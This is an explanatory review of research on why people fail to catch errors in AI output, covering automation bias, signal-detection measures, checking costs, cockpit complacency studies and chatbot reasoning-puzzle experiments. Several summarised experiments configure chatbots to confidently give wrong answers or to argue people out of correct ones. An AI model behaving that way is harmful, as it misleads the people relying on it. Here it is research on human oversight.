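# What makes people miss errors in AI output

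## How error detection is defined and measured

AI systems make mistakes, and the usual safeguard is a person, often the user, who looks at the output before anyone acts on it. *Rick Steves' Protege Shares When You Should And Shouldn't Use AI*, an article on the travel site Islands, retells a BBC News story about a couple in Japan who planned a sunset hike with ChatGPT. The chatbot's answer gave 5:30 p.m. as the time of the last cable car down the mountain. When the couple reached the station, it had already closed, and they had no way down. Checking the operator's timetable would presumably have revealed the mistake.

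Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems, as Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) note in *Keeping an Eye on AI*. Experiments can test whether those people catch errors, but the results depend a good deal on what the experimenters count as catching one.

### Noticing, rejecting, correcting, trusting

The couple could have noticed that the time looked doubtful, refused to plan around it, or found the right time and used that instead. How far they trusted ChatGPT is a fourth thing, which a researcher would learn mostly by asking them. Studies often measure one of these four things and draw conclusions about another.

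People who notice an error do not always act on it. Gaube and colleagues separate monitoring, which includes detecting a problem, from intervening, which means correcting an output, halting a process or passing the case to someone else. An overseer may see a problem but lack the authority to intervene. People may also notice a problem and accept the output anyway. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) logged the mouse and keyboard activity of 77 people working with a chatbot. One pattern they linked to heavy reliance was hesitating, asking the chatbot a follow-up question and then accepting its misinformation. Recording only final answers cannot distinguish these users from users who never had a doubt.

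Correcting an error takes more knowledge than rejecting the output that contains it. A doctor may know that a dose is dangerous without knowing the safe one. Many experiments count either response as catching the error. That is reasonable if the aim is to measure whether errors get through, but it doesn't show whether the person could have finished the job without help.

Trust is an attitude and reliance is a behavior. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, point out that the two do not rise and fall together, because people also rely on a system to save time or reduce their workload. Someone in a hurry may use an answer they only half believe. Confidence is also a poor stand-in for detection. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of people overseeing a coding agent, found that confident participants often missed defects,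 so it separately measures how well participants think they are overseeing the agent, what they do, and what they catch.

### Over-reliance and automation bias

Over-reliance means accepting or acting on an AI output that is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting one that is correct. Both definitions depend on the outcome, which can be unfair to the person. *Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, a Microsoft research synthesis by Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu, repeats an example from the researchers Fok and Weld in which a person who is right 60% of the time uses an AI that is right 99.999% of the time. Following the AI when unsure is plainly the better policy, but it counts as over-reliance on the rare occasion when the AI is wrong. Fok and Weld would instead grade the person's strategy by whether they relied on whichever party was more likely to be right. Most experiments still use outcomes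 because those can be counted.

Automation bias is the tendency to give an automated system's suggestion more weight than the other available evidence warrants. Researchers use it to explain over-reliance, so the two terms are not interchangeable. The idea comes from research on aviation and process control. An older definition describes automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing".

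Automation bias takes two forms, and *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment that shows both. In it, 120 medical students prescribed drugs for nine invented patients. Each patient's list contained one drug that was dangerous for that patient. In some scenarios the prescribing software raised a correct alert, in others it gave no alerts, and in the rest it flagged a safe drug instead of the dangerous one. A student who withheld the safe drug because of the false alarm made a commission error, which means following wrong advice. A student who prescribed the dangerous drug made an omission error, which in automation research means failing to act because the system gave no alert.

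The errors people make with chatbot advice are mostly commission errors, like the one with the cable-car time. Omission errors become more likely when people use an AI as a detector, for instance to search a contract for unusual clauses, and take an empty result as proof that there is nothing to find.

People also miss errors when working unaided, so an omission error does not by itself show automation bias. In a study by Lyell and colleagues, students missed the dangerous drug in 49% of scenarios without software support and in 78% when the software wrongly raised no alert. Only the difference of 29 percentage points can be attributed to the software.

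### Catch rate, false rejection rate and sensitivity

Suppose two reviewers each check 100 AI outputs, of which 20 are wrong. Reviewer A rejects 12 of the wrong outputs and 8 of the 80 correct ones, which makes 84 right decisions (12 rejections and 72 acceptances). Reviewer B accepts everything without reading it and makes 80 right decisions. B's overall accuracy is almost as high as A's, even though B caught none of the errors.

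The catch rate, the share of wrong outputs that a reviewer notices and rejects or corrects, differs between A and B. It is 60% for A and zero for B. A reviewer who rejects all 100 outputs would have a catch rate of 100%, so we also need the false rejection rate, the share of correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly rejects. For A it is 8 out of 80, or 10%.

Signal detection theory combines the two rates. The theory describes how well an observer tells a signal from background noise, and Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply it to people who look for inaccurate or unfair AI outputs. Here a wrong output is the signal. Imagine that every output gives the reviewer some degree of suspicion, that suspicion follows one bell curve for correct outputs and another, further up the scale, for wrong ones, and that the reviewer rejects whatever lies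 above a cut-off. Sensitivity, written d', is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations, as *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) defines it for curves of equal width. The formula is

d' = z(catch rate) − z(false rejection rate),

where z converts a share into the matching position on a standard bell curve. For A, z(0.60) is 0.25 and z(0.10) is −1.28, so d' is about 1.5. A reviewer who cannot tell wrong from right at all has equal rates and a d' of zero.

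B's d' can't be calculated directly, because the z of zero is minus infinity and subtracting one minus infinity from another has no answer. A common correction adds half a rejection to each count and one to each total. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) uses it to measure how well people tell AI teammates from human ones. For B, the correction turns the two zeros into 0.5/21 and 0.5/81 and gives a d' of about 0.5, even though B has read nothing. That result is an artefact of adding the same half rejection to 20 outputs and to 80. When an experiment has only a few planted errors (mistakes the experimenters inserted on purpose), it is worth checking the raw catch rate before the d'.

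The criterion is the position of the cut-off, which reflects a person's general readiness to accept or reject. It is usually calculated as minus one half of the sum of the two z values, which gives about 0.5 for reviewer A. Here a positive number means the person leans towards accepting, but papers differ on the sign. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) counts accepting correct advice as the hit, so a negative number in that paper means the person accepts readily. Two more invented reviewers show the effect of changing the criterion while sensitivity stays fixed.

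| Reviewer | Wrong outputs rejected (of 20) | Correct outputs rejected (of 80) | Right overall | Catch rate | d' | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 8 | 84% | 60% | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| B, accepts everything | 0 | 0 | 80% | 0% | undefined | undefined |
| C, no lean either way | about 16 | about 18 | 78% | 78% | 1.5 | 0 |
| D, maximises right decisions | about 9 | about 4 | 85% | 45% | 1.5 | 0.9 |

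C catches the most errors but has the lowest overall accuracy in the table, below the reviewer who read nothing. D is based on a standard result, which *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) explains: the best criterion depends on how common the signal is and on the payoffs for each kind of mistake. If a fifth of outputs are wrong and both kinds of mistake are equally bad, a reviewer with A's sensitivity makes the most correct decisions by letting more than half of the errors through. An employer who rewards overall accuracy is therefore rewarding missed errors, unless errors are very common or missing one is worse than a needless rejection.

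These measures assume that an output is either right or wrong, which suits a yes-or-no diagnosis better than a chatbot's essay. A ten-paragraph itinerary with one wrong closing time could count as one wrong output, or as nine correct paragraphs and one wrong one, and the choice changes the catch rate and false rejection rate. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest measuring acceptance part by part, or comparing the AI's draft with the user's final text to see how much the user kept. Someone still has to check whether the kept text was correct.

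### The usual study designs

Most of the evidence comes from experiments with planted errors, so the experimenters know exactly what there was to catch and can place the errors where participants have a fair chance of catching them. Liu and colleagues, for example, inserted misinformation into a chatbot's answers on three tasks. Participants could judge a survival quiz from common sense, an article summary from the text in front of them, and a trip plan by searching online. But the experimenters also decide how frequent and how obvious the errors are. A critical review, *Augmentation or erosion?*, makes a related objection to a well-known experiment in which radiologists read 40 test mammograms, 12 of them with a wrong suggestion from a simulated AI. It argues that the experiment measured how people respond to purported AI advice, and that the figures do not carry straight over to a deployed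 product. A real product with a 30% error rate would probably not stay in clinical use for long. Frequent errors may put participants on their guard, while knowing that no patient will suffer may relax them, and nobody can say in general which effect is larger. Differences between conditions within one experiment are safer to generalise than the catch rates themselves.

A group that works without AI provides the baseline that Lyell and colleagues needed. The comparison is most useful when it is split by whether the AI was right, as *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) does, because otherwise gains when the AI is right can hide losses when it is wrong. But people who work without AI have no AI answers to review, so they have no catch rate to compare. The comparison also gives only averages. It can show how much wrong advice lowered accuracy, but not which participants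 it misled or whether any of them had noticed the problem.

Other experimenters ask people for an answer, show them the AI's advice and then ask again. They can then calculate the switch fraction, which is the share of cases in which people abandon their first answer for the AI's. For numerical answers, they can calculate the weight of advice, which is the distance a person moves from their first answer divided by the distance between that answer and the advice. Someone who estimates 100, sees an AI estimate of 200 and settles on 150 has a weight of 0.5. These measures separate following the AI from having already agreed with it. They can't show how people behave when nobody makes them think first, and hardly anyone drafts their own version of a report before asking a chatbot for one. Committing to an answer first is itself a bit of checking, and it gives people something to defend.

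Logs from ordinary use avoid the artificial setting of experiments. They record whether people opened the cited sources, edited the text or pasted it whole when their own work was at stake. But they don't record whether each output was correct, so an analyst can see that a user did not check without knowing whether there was an error to find. Incident reports do identify errors, but only those that somebody has discovered, and they don't count the outputs that people used safely. This limits studies such as that of Ibrahim and colleagues, who used language models to look for signs of over-reliance in 1,339 entries in the AI Incident Database. One remedy is the audit recommended in *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), in which independent examiners inspect finished work for defects without knowing whether AI had a part in it. Such audits are rare, perhaps because they are expensive.

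### When a check is worth its cost

Not every unchecked output is a lapse. Checking takes time and effort, and the error it guards against may be rare or cheap. Let p be the chance that an output is wrong, q the chance that a check finds the error if there is one, L the loss if the error gets through (less whatever it would cost to fix) and c the cost of the check. Checking pays if

p × q × L > c.

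Suppose a check finds 60% of errors and costs $4 of somebody's time, and a missed error costs $200. If 5% of outputs are wrong, the check prevents an average of $6 in losses per output, so it is worth doing. If 2% are wrong, it prevents only $2.40, so it is better to skip it. The break-even error rate is 3.3%.

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh effort against benefit in roughly this way, though perhaps not consciously. They argue against the view that over-reliance is an unavoidable product of cognitive bias. Their account also offers a reason why AI explanations so often fail to help. An explanation doesn't reduce c if verifying it takes as much effort as doing the task. The researchers used mazes in their experiments, and a path drawn through a maze is quick to verify.

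The L in the formula is the loss to whoever does the checking. If an employee bears only $50 of the $200, a check at a 5% error rate is worth $1.50 to the employee and $6 to everyone together, and the employee will skip it. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) mathematically models this gap between a worker's interests and an institution's. In the model, small differences in people's ability to verify can move them from careful checking to none, even without bias. A low catch rate is therefore weak evidence of automation bias unless the experimenters also know what checking cost and who stood to lose.

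Lijo models how long a worker should spend checking a draft. In the model, the chance of finding an error rises steeply in the first minutes of checking and then levels off. Suppose finding an error takes 5 minutes on average, repairing it takes 10, and missing it wastes 600. Checking is then worthwhile only if more than about 0.85% of drafts are wrong. The best checking time is about 12 minutes at a 10% error rate and under a minute at 1%. Across that range, the share of drafts that go out with an error stays at 0.85%, because the worker responds to a more accurate system by checking for less time. The paper is a preprint with no human participants, so these results describe an ideal worker, and real workers may behave differently.

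Actual workers do not know the error rate p and have only a belief about it. In Lijo's example, a worker who thinks the system is ten times more reliable than it is can save about 12 minutes of checking per task but lose 33.5 minutes overall once the effects of the extra missed errors are included. Learning the true rate is slow. To be 95% confident that it is below 0.85%, someone would have to check 352 drafts and find no errors in any of them.

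A more serious problem for the account is an effect known as "looking but not seeing". Lyell and colleagues mention human-factors experiments in which participants viewed all the information they needed and still followed the wrong advice. One can describe this as a low q, but then q includes whatever the account fails to explain. Since experimenters rarely measure all four quantities as the participant sees them, almost any single result can be made to fit afterward. The account is therefore useful only for predicting what happens when one quantity changes, and the cases that follow test several of these predictions.

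Cognitive load, the demand that a task and its surroundings place on attention and working memory, should reduce detection because it makes checking take more effort and each check less likely to succeed. Time pressure should have the same effects. Higher stakes should lead to more checking, provided the checker bears the loss, but extra checking catches little if the person lacks the knowledge to recognise the error. Greater reliability should lower the catch rate because checking is no longer worthwhile, and this can leave users worse off. In the $200 example, users check a system that makes 5 errors per 100 outputs and miss 2 of them on average. If the system improves to 3 errors per 100, checking is no longer worthwhile, so users miss all 3.

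## Watching an automated system while doing other work

People usually check an AI's output while doing other work, such as finishing a report or following a meeting. Psychologists studied this situation in simulated cockpits long before chatbots existed, and their experiments are still the main evidence that cognitive load makes people miss a machine's errors.

### The flight-simulator experiments

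*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) describes two experiments in which 40 people worked on a simple flight simulation for four 30-minute sessions. Participants did a tracking task by hand and managed the aircraft's fuel while an automated routine monitored the engine display for malfunctions. The participants had to catch any malfunctions the routine missed, as it sometimes did, and overlooking one was an omission error.

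The researchers varied the routine's reliability, meaning the share of malfunctions it detected. For some participants, it stayed either low or high throughout. For others, it switched between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with constant reliability were catching substantially fewer of the routine's failures than people with changing reliability. Parasuraman and colleagues called this complacency. When monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently, and it made no difference whether reliability changed.

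That last result rules out the simplest explanation, that the failures were too hard to see. It also counts against boredom as the cause, since watching gauges with nothing else to do is presumably duller than flying. Workload alone wasn't enough to cause the problem, because people who had the same three tasks did much better when the automation's reliability varied. Detection suffered when people were busy and the automation's reliability stayed constant.

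In a follow-up with twelve people, moving the automated task to the centre of the display did not change the result. This is evidence against the objection that the screen layout was to blame because the extra tasks took people's eyes off the gauges. But the follow-up has a second problem. The routine caught 87.5% of malfunctions for six people and alternated between 87.5% and 56.25% for the other six. The second group had more than twice as many failures to find (about 28% of malfunctions, against 12.5%), which may have kept them alert regardless of the alternation. This second problem applies less to the 1993 experiments because some of their constant-reliability participants had a routine that was poor throughout.

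### Where attention goes

In a 2010 review, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey proposed that people move their limited attention to the tasks that seem to need it. A tracking task goes visibly wrong as soon as someone neglects it, while an automated display seems to need no attention. The more dependable the display seems, the less often people look at it. *The Impact of LLM-Assistants on Software Developer Productivity* (2025) summarises Parasuraman and Manzey's definition of complacency in three parts: a person is monitoring an automated system, does so infrequently, and performs worse as a result.

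Checking an automated system less often could make a person miss many more failures. If a failure stays visible for 10 seconds, someone who glances at the gauges every 10 seconds will always have a chance to see it, but someone who glances every 40 seconds will look during only a quarter of failures, even with the same eyesight and knowledge.

This fits the earlier rule that checking is worthwhile when p × q × L > c. For a busy pilot, c is whatever goes wrong with the steering during a glance at the automated system. With no other task, c is close to zero, so the pilot has no reason to look away from the system. Changing reliability may also stop people from settling on a low estimate of p, the chance of an error.

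Two findings are hard to explain with the attention account. First, the constant condition did worse even though it included people whose routine was always poor, who should have learned that it needed watching. Perhaps the people with a good routine accounted for most of the difference. Second, the twelve-person follow-up found no evidence of a trade-off between tasks. If attention is a fixed quantity, people who watch the gauges more should do worse at something else, though a sample of twelve could easily miss a modest trade-off.

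Not every experiment of the period found complacency. In a simulation of air traffic control, the researchers expected people to detect conflicts between aircraft less efficiently when a computer aid usually flagged them, but the results did not support this. The participants' job was monitoring, so they may have had little else to distract them, though this is an explanation after the fact.

### Rare errors are a different problem from load

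A more reliable system makes fewer errors, and people catch a smaller share of errors when they are rare. One reason is that looking for them pays less. Another is that a rare error gives people little practice in recognising one. A third is that the best criterion depends on how common errors are, even for someone who reads every output with full attention. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, that criterion is

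criterion = ln((1 − p) / p) / d',

where p is again the error rate and ln is the natural logarithm. As p falls, the best criterion rises, so a sensible reviewer needs stronger grounds for suspicion before rejecting anything.

Workload can reduce d' without changing the error rate, p. The first row of the table shows reviewer D from the earlier table, who has a d' of 1.53 and the best criterion for a 20% error rate. In the second row, errors are rarer and the reviewer has adjusted the criterion to match. In the third, the error rate and criterion are the same as in the first, but d' falls to 1.0, as it might with a distracting second task.

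| Situation | Catch rate | False rejection rate | Errors missed per 1,000 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of outputs wrong, full attention | 45% | 5% | 111 |
| 5% of outputs wrong, full attention | 12% | 0.4% | 44 |
| 20% of outputs wrong, distracted | 34% | 8% | 131 |

Rarity lowers the catch rate more than distraction does here, but distraction lets more errors through in total because there are more errors to miss. The false rejection rate helps to tell the two apart, since it falls when errors become rare and rises when the reviewer can no longer tell good output from bad. A rise therefore points to distraction, but a fall could have either cause, because an overloaded reviewer may give up and accept everything, which lowers both the catch rate and the false rejection rate just as rarity does.

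*Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) has some evidence on how people shift between suspicion and acceptance. Non-experts did an art task in which the AI's advice was misleading on 5 trials and correct on 19. On the misleading trials, performance fell from a baseline of 51% to 34%. The participants who did best on those trials tended to be less accurate on the other 19 (a rank correlation of −0.42). Many of them seem to have been more willing to reject advice in general but no better at spotting bad advice. In another test in the paper, the AI's quality dropped partway through. Performance fell sharply and then partly recovered, so people do adapt to a change in reliability, but their performance suffers before they do.

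### Does the result hold for language models?

The effect may be weaker with a chatbot because a wrong sentence stays on the page. An engine failure may pass while the pilot is looking elsewhere, but a busy reader can come back to the sentence unless there is a time limit, which the next case covers. However, a wrong sentence looks much like a correct one, and checking it may mean finding a source and holding two claims in mind. Doing other work at the same time should make that harder.

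Few experiments from 2025 and 2026 give some users of a language model a second task, more interruptions or more material to review, and then compare the share of errors each group caught. Gaube and colleagues list available time and resources among the factors that affect oversight, but they also write that the conditions for effective oversight "are yet to be understood". In the experiment described earlier, Liu and colleagues made the task hard enough that participants would need the chatbot to finish in time. All participants faced this time pressure, so the experiment has no group under less pressure for comparison.

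Supervising several AI agents at once is perhaps the closest modern equivalent of monitoring a cockpit. In *ParallelPilot* (2026), people oversaw coding agents that worked in parallel, using either a new interface or a baseline one. With the new interface, they ran about one more agent at a time and completed more work in less time, but their ratings of trust in the output hardly changed. The study can't isolate the effect of supervising more agents, because it compared interfaces and let participants choose how many agents to run. Those who ran more may simply have been better at supervising them. Completed work is also a poor measure of error detection, since people can finish sooner by accepting defective code.

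The AI tool itself can interrupt people. *The Impact of LLM-Assistants on Software Developer Productivity* cites a laboratory experiment in which some professional developers found the coding assistant Copilot distracting because its suggestions came too quickly to understand. It also cites a study in which software engineers who took a programming exam with Google's Bard chatbot showed all three features of complacency, which suggests that complacency also occurs with language models. But the researchers did not vary the engineers' workload, so the study can't show that workload caused the complacency.

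People do not always rely on AI more when a task is harder. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes an experiment by Toker and Akgun in which the amount of AI-generated content fell as tasks moved towards higher-order thinking. This is weaker evidence about missed errors than about reliance. People may have found the AI's text less useful for the harder tasks, and someone who copies less of it may still miss errors in the part they copy.

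### Making people think about an AI's plan

Designers can try to make busy people look more closely by adding a cognitive forcing function, a step in a procedure or interface that people must think about before they can continue. The idea comes from fields such as medicine and aviation, where checklists and diagnostic "time-outs" serve this purpose. In earlier work, Buçinca and colleagues found that such steps reduced over-reliance on AI advice, but people often found the most effective ones frustrating. The extra step also risks adding to the load it is supposed to counteract.

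Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested forcing functions on AI-generated plans, the lists of steps that some AI tools show before or alongside their work. The researchers recruited 214 people online and gave each of them five writing tasks. In each task, participants read some source material, clicked a button to get a plan and a draft, and rated how ready the AI's work was to use. They then went through one of four conditions:

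- **Assumptions** (45 people): pick at least one step of the plan and say what the AI must have assumed in proposing it, either from a list of options or in one's own words.
- **What-if** (50 people): pick the most critical step and say how the result would change if that step failed or were different.
- **Both** (59 people): answer the assumptions question and then the what-if question.
- **No prompt** (60 people): click "Proceed".

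Afterwards participants rated the work again and wrote feedback on it. Three of the five plans contained a planted error that carried over into the draft. A plan for analysing product reviews had an incorrect step, one for tidying up council minutes was missing an essential step, and one for summarising a news article included irrelevant steps. The researchers counted it as over-reliance when a participant's feedback accepted one of these three outputs. Everyone saw the same plans and drafts, so differences in the AI's output can't explain differences between the groups.

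The only significant difference between any two groups was between the assumptions group, which had the lowest rate of over-reliance, and the what-if group, which had the highest. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the assumptions prompt "most effectively reduced overreliance", but the difference between that prompt and no prompt was not significant. The result could mean that the assumptions prompt reduced over-reliance, that the what-if prompt increased it, or both.

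The effect is modest. The researchers report χ² = 10.25 and an effect size of V = 0.19, which implies a gap of at most about 19 percentage points between the two groups. The 95 participants across the two groups each made three judgements about outputs with errors, for a total of 285. The reported V equals √(10.25/285), so the test treated all 285 judgements as independent. But a careful participant is likely to be careful all three times, so the test probably understates the uncertainty.

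The preprint also contains a statistical model of accuracy on all five tasks, including the two without errors, that allows for repeated judgements by the same person. In this model, the assumptions group has the lowest accuracy, at 33%, compared with 42% for both prompts, 52% for no prompt and 58% for what-if. These results are hard to interpret because the raw data show exactly the reverse order, with the assumptions group first, yet the preprint describes the two sets of results as consistent.

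One possible explanation is that the outcome was coded in reverse, so that the model predicts *inaccurate* feedback. That would also explain why accuracy on tasks with errors is higher in the model but lower in the raw data. If so, adjusted accuracy would be 67% for the assumptions group and 48% for the no-prompt group, a much better result for the prompt than the one in the main text.

For the comparison between people who examined assumptions and people who had no prompt, the appendix gives p = 0.002 in one place and p = 0.33 in another, where it corrects for multiple comparisons. The correction doesn't seem to explain the gap, because four groups allow six pairwise comparisons and multiplying 0.002 by six gives only 0.012. Until someone reanalyses the data, the safest reading is that people who examined assumptions missed fewer errors than people who answered what-if questions, and that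 the benefit over having no prompt is unproven.

### Whether the prompts added load

Ghosh and colleagues measured load with the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire. After each task, participants rated its mental demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance on five-point scales. The average did not differ significantly between the four groups (p = 0.39). Participants also rated the mental demand of the prompts, and they rated the assumptions prompt significantly less demanding than the two prompts together.

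People did report more load on the questionnaire for the product reviews (971 words of source material and a 521-word draft) than for the news article (465 words of source material and a 118-word draft). This comparison is the closest the experiment comes to varying the amount of material. But the two tasks also differed in subject, type of error and position in the session, so the comparison doesn't show how volume affects the catch rate.

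It is a little surprising that a prompt designed to make people think harder didn't significantly change their reported load. That result doesn't prove the load was equal. The prompt may also have replaced some effort instead of adding to it. In separate interviews with 12 people, one participant said the assumptions prompt "guided me on what path to take". If a prompt raises mental demand but lowers frustration, the average of the two can stay the same.

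Other review procedures have raised reported mental load. In *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (2025), people who used one version of a step-by-step workflow for checking an AI's advice reported significantly higher mental load than every other group, on the same questionnaire. On the seven tasks where the advice was correct, the control group was also more accurate than people who used the workflow. Breaking a review into steps can evidently take more effort and make people reject good advice, so the result with the assumptions prompt may not apply to forcing functions in general.

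The main alternative to a questionnaire is to measure performance on a second task. Participants might press a key whenever they hear a tone while they review a draft. If they respond more slowly or miss more tones, the review is presumably leaving them less spare capacity. This measure could disagree with the questionnaire because people rate their load from memory, and in an experiment like the one on AI plans, each person sees only one condition and has nothing to compare it with. People may also call an absorbing task easy when it left them no attention for the tone, or report a heavy load from a tedious one when they skimmed the draft with plenty of capacity to spare.

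Listening for a tone competes with reading only to the extent that both use the same mental resources, so a demanding review might barely affect how well people detect the tone. Extra tasks can also make people miss errors, as the flight-simulator experiments showed. An experimenter who measures load this way therefore needs another group to review the same drafts without the tone, to find out how many errors the listening task caused people to miss.

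## Reasoning puzzles with a chatbot that is sometimes wrong

People in the flight simulator missed failures partly because they were looking elsewhere, but someone who asks a chatbot a question has the answer in front of them and often nothing else to do. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) tested how often people in that situation catch a wrong answer, and whether a time limit, or payment combined with feedback, changes the rate. They registered their hypotheses in advance and ran three experiments, covering 1,372 people and 9,593 attempts at short puzzles.

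### Puzzles with a tempting wrong answer

The puzzles came from the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short numerical problems that each have a wrong answer that comes quickly to mind. In one item from *The prospect of a fair outcome triggers prosocial behaviour* (2026), an athletics team has won 60 medals, and its tall members have won three times as many as its short members. The task is to work out how many the short members won. The correct answer is 15, which leaves 45 for the tall members. The tempting answer is 20, which is 60 divided by three, but that would leave 40 for the tall members, only twice as many.

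Shaw and Nave gave each participant seven items of this kind, reworded because many people already know the classic versions and can answer them from memory. Participants with AI access had a chat window running OpenAI's GPT-4o next to each item. They could ask it anything or ignore it.

Hidden prompts controlled how the model answered questions about the current item. It gave the correct answer on about half the items, chosen at random, and confidently gave the tempting wrong answer on the rest, always with a short explanation. If the medals puzzle was one of the items chosen for a wrong answer, the chatbot would have answered 20 and given a plausible reason.

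Accepting such an answer is a commission error that is easy to avoid, because checking whether 20 medals fits the puzzle takes a few seconds of arithmetic and no outside source. In the earlier cost rule, c is small and q, the chance that a check succeeds, should be high.

### How much the chatbot changed people's answers

The first study tested 359 people in a university laboratory. The 121 who had no chatbot answered 45.8% of the items correctly. The 238 who had one answered 71.0% correctly when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. The last two averages include the nearly half of items on which people never opened the chat. When people did consult the chatbot, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones, which gives a catch rate of 20.2%.

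Shaw and Nave randomised whether the chatbot was right, but participants chose when to consult it. If they consulted it mainly on puzzles they would have failed anyway, the 79.8% rate of following wrong answers would exaggerate the harm. The published averages allow a rough check. When the chatbot was right, people opened it on 54.4% of items and followed it in 92.7% of those cases, which accounts for about 50 correct answers per 100 items. The other 21 correct answers came from the 46 items on which they didn't open it, a success rate of about 45%. People who had no chatbot scored almost exactly the same, so participants don't seem to have saved it for the puzzles they would have failed. On the items where they consulted a wrong chatbot, accuracy fell from roughly 46% to 20% at most.

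A harder problem is that the chatbot's wrong answer was also the answer people tend to give unaided. Someone who thinks of 20, asks the chatbot, sees 20 and types 20 counts as having followed it. *Code Owns the Simulation, Jev Owns the Evaluation* (2026) reprints results from a 2023 study by Hagendorff and colleagues, in which 455 people gave the tempting answer to 55% of such items and some other wrong answer to about 7%. In Shaw and Nave's first study, people without a chatbot got 54.2% of items wrong, presumably mostly with the tempting answer. Subtracting 54.2% from 79.8% leaves about 26 percentage points, or a little more, for the chatbot's influence. That is close to the difference Lyell and colleagues found with silent prescribing software.

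Asking people for their own answer first removes this problem. Jones, Wong and colleagues did this in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), using two-choice questions about science, logic and probability. In their third experiment, a chatbot argued against the correct answer that each student was most confident about. Confidence in those answers averaged 95%. Among students who had received no feedback on their earlier answers, 38% to 48% switched to the wrong answer, depending on the chatbot's record. So a chatbot can talk people out of correct answers as well as confirm their mistakes. However, the researchers had told the model to be as persuasive as possible, and a conversation of several messages applies more pressure than a short explanation.

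### A 30-second limit

In Shaw and Nave's second study, 228 of 485 participants had 30 seconds per item and the rest had no time limit. Everyone could use the chatbot on all items except one, which was randomly placed and served as the baseline. The time limit reduced accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6% on the baseline item and from 51.9% to 38.9% on the items with the chatbot. Participants opened the chat about as often with the limit as without it.

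People followed 74.6% of the chatbot's wrong answers without a time limit and 72.3% with one, although the share should have risen if time pressure makes checking harder. Yet when Shaw and Nave pooled all their experiments, they found that time pressure increased "cognitive surrender", their term for adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny.

The pooled analysis covers the items on which people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, sorted by what happened next. The first row of the table below is approximate because it comes from the rounded differences that Shaw and Nave report.

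| Condition | Followed the wrong answer | Rejected it and answered correctly | Rejected it and still answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| No time limit, payment or feedback | about 76% | about 18% | about 6% |
| 30-second limit | 80% | 6.2% | 13.8% |
| Payment and feedback | 57.9% | 37.1% | about 5% |

The time limit raised the share of wrong chatbot answers that people followed by only about four percentage points, but it cut the share they corrected by two-thirds. Without the limit, people followed about four wrong answers for each one they corrected, compared with about 13 under the limit. This threefold increase matches the odds ratio of 3.19 that Shaw and Nave report. Their statistical model evidently compares following with correcting and excludes people who rejected the chatbot's answer but gave another wrong one.

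Both findings can hold because people under the time limit departed from the chatbot's wrong answers about as often as people without it, but reached the right answer much less often when they did. The size of that drop is uncertain, since the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 1.03 to 9.88. Shaw and Nave also scored unanswered items as wrong, so some of the apparent rejections may come from people who ran out of time. Different handling of those items might explain why the rate of following wrong answers under the limit is 80% in the pooled table but 72.3% in the second study.

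The time limit had a clearer effect on how often people followed the chatbot's correct answers. They followed 80.3% of them without the limit and 67.4% with it, so under time pressure they followed right answers slightly less often than wrong ones. Some people may have opened the chat, run short of time and typed their first thought, which seems more likely than a preference for wrong answers. A wrong first thought could count as following the chatbot when it was wrong and as overriding it when it was right. The limit's effects on following right and wrong answers did not differ significantly (p = 0.10), so this pattern may also be noise.

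A correct chatbot more than offset the effect of the time limit. Under the limit, people who opened the chat at least twice answered 71.3% of items correctly when the chatbot was right, compared with a baseline of 46.9% without a time limit. When the chatbot was wrong, they answered 12.1% correctly.

### Payment and immediate feedback

The third study recruited 450 people online. One group earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately after each item whether they were right. The other group received neither the bonus nor the feedback. Payment and feedback together raised the share of the chatbot's wrong answers that people rejected from 20.0% to 42.3%, the largest improvement in any of the three studies.

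The rates at which people rejected the chatbot's right answers make it possible to calculate sensitivity and criterion for each condition.

| Condition | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | d' | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 20.2% | 7.3% | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| Study 2, no limit | 25.4% | 19.7% | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Study 2, 30-second limit | 27.7% | 32.6% | −0.1 | 0.5 |
| Study 3, no payment or feedback | 20.0% | 12.4% | 0.3 | 1.0 |
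| Study 3, payment and feedback | 42.3% | 7.8% | 1.2 | 0.8 |

The d' values are rough because a person's own first thought affects both rejection rates. Still, payment and feedback mainly raised sensitivity. People rejected fewer right answers with them, whereas greater suspicion alone would have made people reject more answers of both kinds. In the group with neither payment nor feedback, the rejection rates for wrong and right answers did not differ reliably.

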